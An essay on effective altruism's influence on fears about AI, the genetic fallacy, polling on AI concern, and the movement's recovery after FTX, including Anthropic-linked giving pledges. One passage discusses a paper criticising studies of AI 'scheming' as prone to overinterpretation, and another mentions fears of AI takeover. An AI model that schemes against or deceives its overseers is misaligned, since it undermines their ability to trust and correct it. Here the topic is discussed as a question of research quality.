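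Some critics go further and use the word "cult". Torres did so in September 2026, but much of the evidence Torres gives is about hypocrisy, such as a Czech château bought with Bankman-Fried's money and MacAskill's book party at a restaurant where the tasting menu cost $438. Torres compares the movement's leaders to televangelists. Cults usually have a single leader and make it hard to leave, while effective altruism has no single leader and loses members all the time. The women who told Huet that they had lost friends and job offers after complaining provide better evidence for the charge, but they were describing parts of the Bay Area scene, and the movement is spread over 40 countries.

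In *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, the columnist d'Ancona (2026) applies the word "cult" to a company of 5,300 people. He calculates that the pledges of Anthropic's founders and staff, together with the company's own contributions, come to $390 billion at the opening share price, but he rejects the idea that the good guys have won. He thinks people sure of their own virtue have gained enormous power and ended up in "cult-like and even explicitly religious places". He also warns that Anthropic is bringing an AI apocalypse closer, so he shares the fear the company is famous for but objects to what its founders have done about it.

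### Does it matter where the fear came from?

Someone who reads these accounts as a reason not to worry is relying on an argument like this:

1. Fear of AI spread through a small, close community.
2. The community's ideas or social life therefore explain why people hold it.
3. The fear is therefore probably mistaken.

Few of the critics would defend all of it. Torres, for one, wants a moratorium on AI research, according to Brennan.

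The first claim is largely true of the years before 2022. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field in which researchers, funders and company staff are often friends, partners or former colleagues, many of them in Berkeley and San Francisco, 13 miles apart. The magazine published this criticism even though its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which gives it a strong reason to be kind to the field.

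The second claim is true of some people. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told Huet that when high-status people said AI risk was vital, others deferred to them to be in "the cool kids group". But people who merely defer should agree with one another. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts in the field, found more opposition than expected to the field's standard views, including the view that the main threat is AI taking over.

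*The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, gives another explanation, that longtermism succeeded because it did not challenge existing wealth and power. This may well explain why billionaires preferred it to movements that would tax them. It explains less about AI, since other rich people have spent as freely to stop the government from regulating AI.

The last step fails even if both claims are true, because how people came to believe something doesn't settle whether it is correct. Assuming that it does is called the genetic fallacy. The same community, through the same forums and group houses, spread the belief that malaria nets save lives cheaply. Nobody concludes from this that the nets don't work, because researchers have tested them. Similarly, Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics", but he also pioneered statistical methods that scientists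 still use.

Nobody can run a trial of human extinction, though, and this gives the critics their best reply. Where direct evidence is scarce, outsiders have to rely partly on how many informed people are worried, and that number means less if those people all influenced one another. Suppose that a reader gives AI a 10% chance of being a serious danger, and that an informed person is twice as likely to be worried if the danger is real. Five people who reached their views separately would change the odds to:

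(0.10 ÷ 0.90) × 2⁵ ≈ 3.6, a probability of 78%

If four of them had simply deferred to the fifth, the reader would really have heard from one person:

(0.10 ÷ 0.90) × 2 ≈ 0.22, a probability of 18%

Insularity therefore makes the agreement much weaker evidence, but even one expert's worry is a reason to be slightly more concerned. Insularity can also affect the research. Transformer quotes a paper that compares studies of "scheming" by AI systems to the ape-language experiments of 50 years ago, in which researchers saw what they hoped to see. A small, overlapping group wrote most of the scheming papers, and people who already fear rogue AI may read too much into a model's odd behaviour. The paper treats the risk as serious and calls for stricter experiments, which is a better response to insularity than counting which researchers live together.

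### Concern outside the movement

By 2026 most American adults were concerned about AI, though very few of them can have had any contact with the community. This is evidence against the claim that the community's social life explains the fear. A national poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% too slow. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that the concern crossed party lines. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

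The poll is weaker evidence about extinction. Respondents were about as likely to want the government to protect workers, and Labow (2026) reported the two findings together in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. A truck driver in Minnesota told the AP that his main worry was self-driving trucks taking his job. Respondents could also want people to stay in control of AI and think that they easily will. And the public's concern isn't fully independent of the movement, because by October the heads of AI companies were on the news asking for a slowdown, and some of them had learned their fears in these circles.

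Academic opinion offers a more informed test. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment work as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, was once as suspicious of it as of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion", but now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Applications to one leading training programme rose about twentyfold in three years. Donors close to effective altruism help to fund that programme, so some applicants may be attracted by the money, but the students' professors include people who used to find the subject embarrassing.

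*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, urged Washington to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. These employees are among the people who know the technology best and have the most to lose financially from slowing it down, so their signatures are hard to dismiss as a pose. But they came from several companies, and their total is only about a fifth of the workforce of Anthropic alone. The letter would be much better evidence of independent concern if its organisers had asked the signatories when and why they first began to worry, because effective altruism helped to staff some of those companies and people with ties to the movement helped with the letter.

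## Predictions that the movement would fade after FTX

Long before Trump's officials attacked effective altruism in September 2026, many people had expected the movement to end. When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the movement lost its most famous donor and a large part of its money for longtermist work. Over the next few years, writers suggested that its money was gone, its reputation was ruined, or the movement itself was dying. These claims should be tested separately, since a movement can lose its reputation and keep its donors.

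### Headlines and forecasts

Much of the early coverage sounded like prediction but made no definite forecast. *Is Effective Altruism Now Defective?* (van Zuylen-Wood, 2022), a *New York* magazine article, described Rocky Schwartz, who ran the movement's New York group, wondering whether Bankman-Fried had wrecked the movement's finances and reputation. Her worry was reasonable, but the headline only asked a question, so it couldn't be proved wrong. The Week's *What crypto’s collapse means for effective altruism and long-termism* quoted a harsher assessment, that some of the movement's institutions were "suddenly broke". This was close to the truth for some grant recipients, but it described their situation in November 2022 rather than predicting the movement's future.

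Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022) gave an idea of the damage. The FTX Future Fund had been expected to supply as much as 40% of that year's longtermist grants. To replace it, the other donors would have had to increase their own giving by two thirds:

40% ÷ 60% ≈ 67%

Three days after the bankruptcy, *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried's 'effective altruism' mindset for FTX troubles* (Beaty and Gamboa, 2022) reported on the shock to philanthropy. Doubts about FTX's promised donations proved justified.

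In *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, the philosophers Táíwò and Stein predicted that the movement would become "a lab and playground for wealthy donors" unless it changed course. A year later, after OpenAI's board had failed to remove Altman, David Sacks said on his podcast that the debacle would "put the nail in the coffin" of effective altruism.

Insiders worried too. In *Building sustainable momentum*, a progress report from the Centre for Effective Altruism, chief executive Zachary Robinson recalled that "downward spirals" after FTX had threatened the movement's future. As late as 2025, the forum post *5 historical case studies for an EA in decline* assumed that effective altruism had stopped growing and was starting to shrink, while acknowledging that this might be wrong.

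### Wenar's "The Deaths of Effective Altruism"

Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, published "The Deaths of Effective Altruism" in *Wired* in March 2024, around the time of Bankman-Fried's sentencing. He invited readers to put Bankman-Fried's "ruinous philosophy on trial". Although the article's title sounded the most final of all, Wenar was arguing that the movement was wrong rather than predicting how long it would last.

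Wenar mainly criticized the belief that donors can know how much good they do. He recalled asking a table of young aid workers which charity saves the most lives. "None of them," one answered, and the others described corrupt officials and projects they could only hope did more good than harm. Wenar wanted GiveWell to weigh the lives its charities save against the damage they may do, for instance when families use malaria nets for fishing. He preferred the approach of a surfer who helps friends on an Indonesian island and tries to hand power over to them.

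GiveWell replied in the forum thread *Leif Wenar's The Deaths of Effective Altruism* that its research already allowed for side effects and that parts of Wenar's article were misleading or inaccurate. It also said that most of his information was publicly available on GiveWell's website. Another philosopher, Richard Pettigrew, argued that neither side effects nor uncertainty is a good enough reason to stop giving, because most of the world's wealth is far from most of its poverty.

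In *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, Schliesser (2024) thought Pettigrew had missed one of Wenar's better points, that aid predictably benefits the people who make careers in it and changes who holds power locally, even when its effect on the poorest is unclear. Schliesser suspected that better laws and institutions might do more good than charity, and noted that South Korea grew rich within a generation without much help from donors. Effective altruists can accept this example and still ask what a donor could have done to bring about that growth.

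Most of this argument was about aid, so Wenar could have won it completely without slowing work on AI. A forum reader guessed that his real purpose was to discourage talented young people from joining. If so, there is little sign that he succeeded. The number of people completing CEA's online courses rose from 561 in 2024 to 769 in 2025, though nobody knows how many would have enrolled if he had written nothing.

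In the discussion of Wenar's later *Open letter to young EAs*, one critic warned that more children would probably die of malaria if his *Wired* article discouraged donors. No one has traced a fall in donations to the article. Pollard reported that Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026, but a donor that large can easily hide the loss of many small ones.

### Edmonds's *Death in a Shallow Pond*

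The philosopher David Edmonds was more hopeful. His book *Death in a Shallow Pond* (2025) follows Singer's drowning child thought experiment from Singer's 1972 paper to the movement it inspired. Neri, in *Death in a Shallow Pond by David Edmonds*, calls the book "the biography of an idea".

In The New Republic's interview *What Happened to Effective Altruism?*, he called the scandals partly a bug and partly a feature. He said longtermism had attracted people from Silicon Valley who cared less than the founders about the global poor, but he didn't want to exaggerate Bankman-Fried's importance. "I think they're recovering," he said. He thought effective altruists had learned not to depend so heavily on a few rich people, and hoped there would be no more catastrophes, adding "famous last words".

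Edmonds was right that the movement would recover, but he gave it too much credit for learning its lesson, since CEA was still listing dependence on a single funder among the movement's risks. He also repeated the story that the movement had drifted from its original mission, saying that effective altruism began "entirely focused on development".

### Conferences, pledges and the forum

The most useful figures on the movement's size come from CEA, which counts the people who use its programmes. Those numbers fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, the direction the pessimists had predicted. The numbers then rose by 20–25% in 2025, depending on how deeply people were involved.

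| People who | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended an EA Global conference | 2,294 | 2,943 | +28% |
| Attended a virtual event | 1,230 | 2,630 | +114% |
| Attended a smaller "EA Summit" | 409 | 1,095 | +168% |
| Logged in to the forum | 11,318 | 11,419 | +1% |
| Read at least 20 forum posts and wrote something | 1,809 | 1,798 | −1% |

Some of this growth came from holding more events. CEA went from three summits to nine, and average attendance fell slightly:

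409 ÷ 3 ≈ 136

1,095 ÷ 9 ≈ 122

The forum hardly grew, but the 2025 London conference was larger than anyone who thought the movement was dying in 2022 would have expected. *A reflection on EA Global London* reports that 1,596 people attended, making it the largest EA Global ever, larger even than those held when Bankman-Fried was funding the movement.

It is harder to say whether the movement as a whole had regained its old size, because CEA's comparison starts in 2024. Suppose that engagement had fallen by 10% in each of the two bad years and then risen by 25%:

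0.90 × 0.90 × 1.25 ≈ 1.01

The movement would have been roughly back where it started. CEA also had a reason to want good numbers. Robinson wrote that a journalist who had hoped to report in early 2025 that effective altruism wasn't dead had no data to prove it, and that "now we have receipts".

Pledges rose too. By the time of the progress report, people at CEA's 2025 conferences had made 151 promises to give away 10% of their income and 205 trial pledges. Giving What We Can counts a trial pledge as a tenth of a full one:

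151 + (205 × 0.10) = 171.5

The equivalent figure for 2024 was 97.7. Giving What We Can estimates that a full pledge leads to about $15,000 in extra high-impact giving over its lifetime, so the 2025 total is worth around $2.6 million. That is a good sign of members' commitment, but it is tiny compared with what FTX had been giving.

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute blamed Oxford's philosophy faculty, which had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. This dispute began two years before FTX failed, so FTX can't have started it, even though the closure looked like another sign of collapse. The scandal may still have made Oxford less willing to save the institute.

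### The name

Predictions about the movement's reputation were more accurate. Mounk explained in *The Problem with Effective Altruism* that Bankman-Fried's fall did so much damage because many of the movement's intellectual leaders were his friends and most of its core institutions relied on his money.

CEA was still struggling to staff its communications team in 2025. It wanted seven people by the end of the year but had only three, after hiring five and losing three. Some candidates were nervous about working for a damaged brand. One applicant had avoided anything that would put effective altruism on her résumé, until she read CEA's April Fools' joke about people who share the movement's ideas but call themselves "adjacent".

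The general public seems to have minded less. Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the movement, surveyed people in early 2025 and found that those familiar with effective altruism mostly viewed it favourably, much as they had a year earlier. The damage was probably worse among people whose careers depended on appearing respectable. Many of them kept working on AI safety but stopped calling themselves effective altruists, so the prediction that the name was ruined was most accurate in AI safety, a field the movement had helped to build.

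Jacobin reported that Manifund, which raises money for effective altruist projects, had recently hired Caroline Ellison, the former head of Alameda, despite considerable uproar.

### The 2026 accounts of a return

*The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published in *The New Republic* in October 2026, said that the movement had briefly faded after FTX and was now back in the news through its "blood feud" with the White House. But the movement itself had begun growing again well before the Defense Department mentioned it. Sacks, who had predicted its end in 2023, was by then among those attacking it.

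Other headlines that autumn were just as dramatic, and the movement's enemies and admirers both had reasons to make it sound powerful. *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026), in *The Nation*, called the movement's excesses far worse than the doomerism Trump complained about. *Qu'est-ce que l'altruisme efficace ?* (Puel, 2026), in a French magazine, promised to explain the most influential and least known philosophy of the AI revolution.

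Harry Levov had gone to see for himself a year earlier. For *Getting Good* (Levov, 2026), published in *The Point*, he attended EA Global in New York in October 2025. Volunteers gave him a shirt printed with three statements: the world is awful, it is better than it once was, and it can still be much better. CEA reported that 78 people, or 8% of those attending, took a full or trial pledge there, which implies a crowd of about 975:

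78 ÷ 0.08 = 975

Levov first heard the drowning child thought experiment from Robinson, who spoke at a college near the farm where Levov was working. Afterwards, Levov and his friends walked through the garden arguing against it, and one held up a tomato as proof that the world was a "mysterious place". Levov tried to forget the story but couldn't. His account is a useful corrective to the coverage of AI executives because it shows the movement still winning people over with an argument about poverty.

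Shultz called effective altruism "ascendant" because Anthropic's listing had enriched employees who he said were "out-and-out effective altruists", were hiding that they were, or were "at least EA-curious". The last group could include almost anyone who thinks carefully about charity. Whether their wealth helps the movement depends on where they give it.

### Money pledged and money given

So far they have mostly made promises. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, calculated that the commitments from Anthropic and its employees, not counting the founders, were worth about $144 billion on 23 November, when the shares closed at $87.64. The founders together hold roughly 1.69 billion shares and have promised 80% of them:

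1.69 billion × 0.80 × $87.64 ≈ $118 billion

| Source | Promised, at that price | Position on 23 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | The fund has its shares but no timetable for giving |
| Employees | $21 billion | Most can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for employees | $49 billion | Not yet available to working charities |
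| Founders | $118 billion | Not legally binding, with most shares locked up for as long as a year |
| Anthropic's gift for Bay Area nonprofits | $50 million | The first $500,000 has gone to a food bank and three other local groups |

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the donation programme. The company matches the shares pledged by longer-serving employees three to one, and those pledged by newer staff one to one. Many of these gifts will go into donor-advised funds, accounts that let donors choose a charity later. The law doesn't require these funds to pay out a minimum each year, so even money that employees have irrevocably given away may take years to reach a charity.

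Anthropic's founders have one less reason than most rich people to break their giving pledge, because each can give away 98% of their shares and still help to control the founders' 50.1% of the vote (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). But the historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

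It is also unclear how much of the money will go to effective altruist causes. In January 2026, Dario Amodei justified the founders' pledge by warning that extreme concentration of wealth could "break society". The Public Benefit Fund may pay people directly, including workers harmed by AI. The US treasury secretary said that at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. The company's first local gifts included one to a firefighters' toy programme. GiveWell would be unlikely to recommend either programme. But some employees have reportedly suggested that they will support effective altruist organisations, so Torres may yet be right that billions will reach the movement.

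Táíwò and Stein's warning about a playground for wealthy donors has held up better than predictions that the movement would fade. Effective altruism survived the loss of Bankman-Fried's money by relying on Moskovitz and Tuna, and its charities are now preparing for donations from another small group of rich technologists. Smaller donors have become more important in some areas. CEA's Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined, though a single Anthropic founder could give far more.

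### AI safety without the movement's good name

AI safety kept growing while effective altruism's reputation was at its worst. Open Philanthropy's grants for the field fell in 2023, but in 2024 the main funders together gave more than FTX and Open Philanthropy had in 2022, even though fewer people were using CEA's programmes. The release of ChatGPT, less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt, probably helped.

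The field did depend on the movement's money and people. Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook, so it survived the crash that destroyed Bankman-Fried's. If he had lost it too, or lost interest in AI, the predictions of 2022 might look much more accurate, because no other donor was giving on the same scale. Anthropic now also gives directly, and has paid $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

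A better reputation might still have helped against the Trump administration's attacks. But AI safety could do without the effective altruism label much more easily than CEA could, because a researcher who stops using it can keep the same job and often the same funder.
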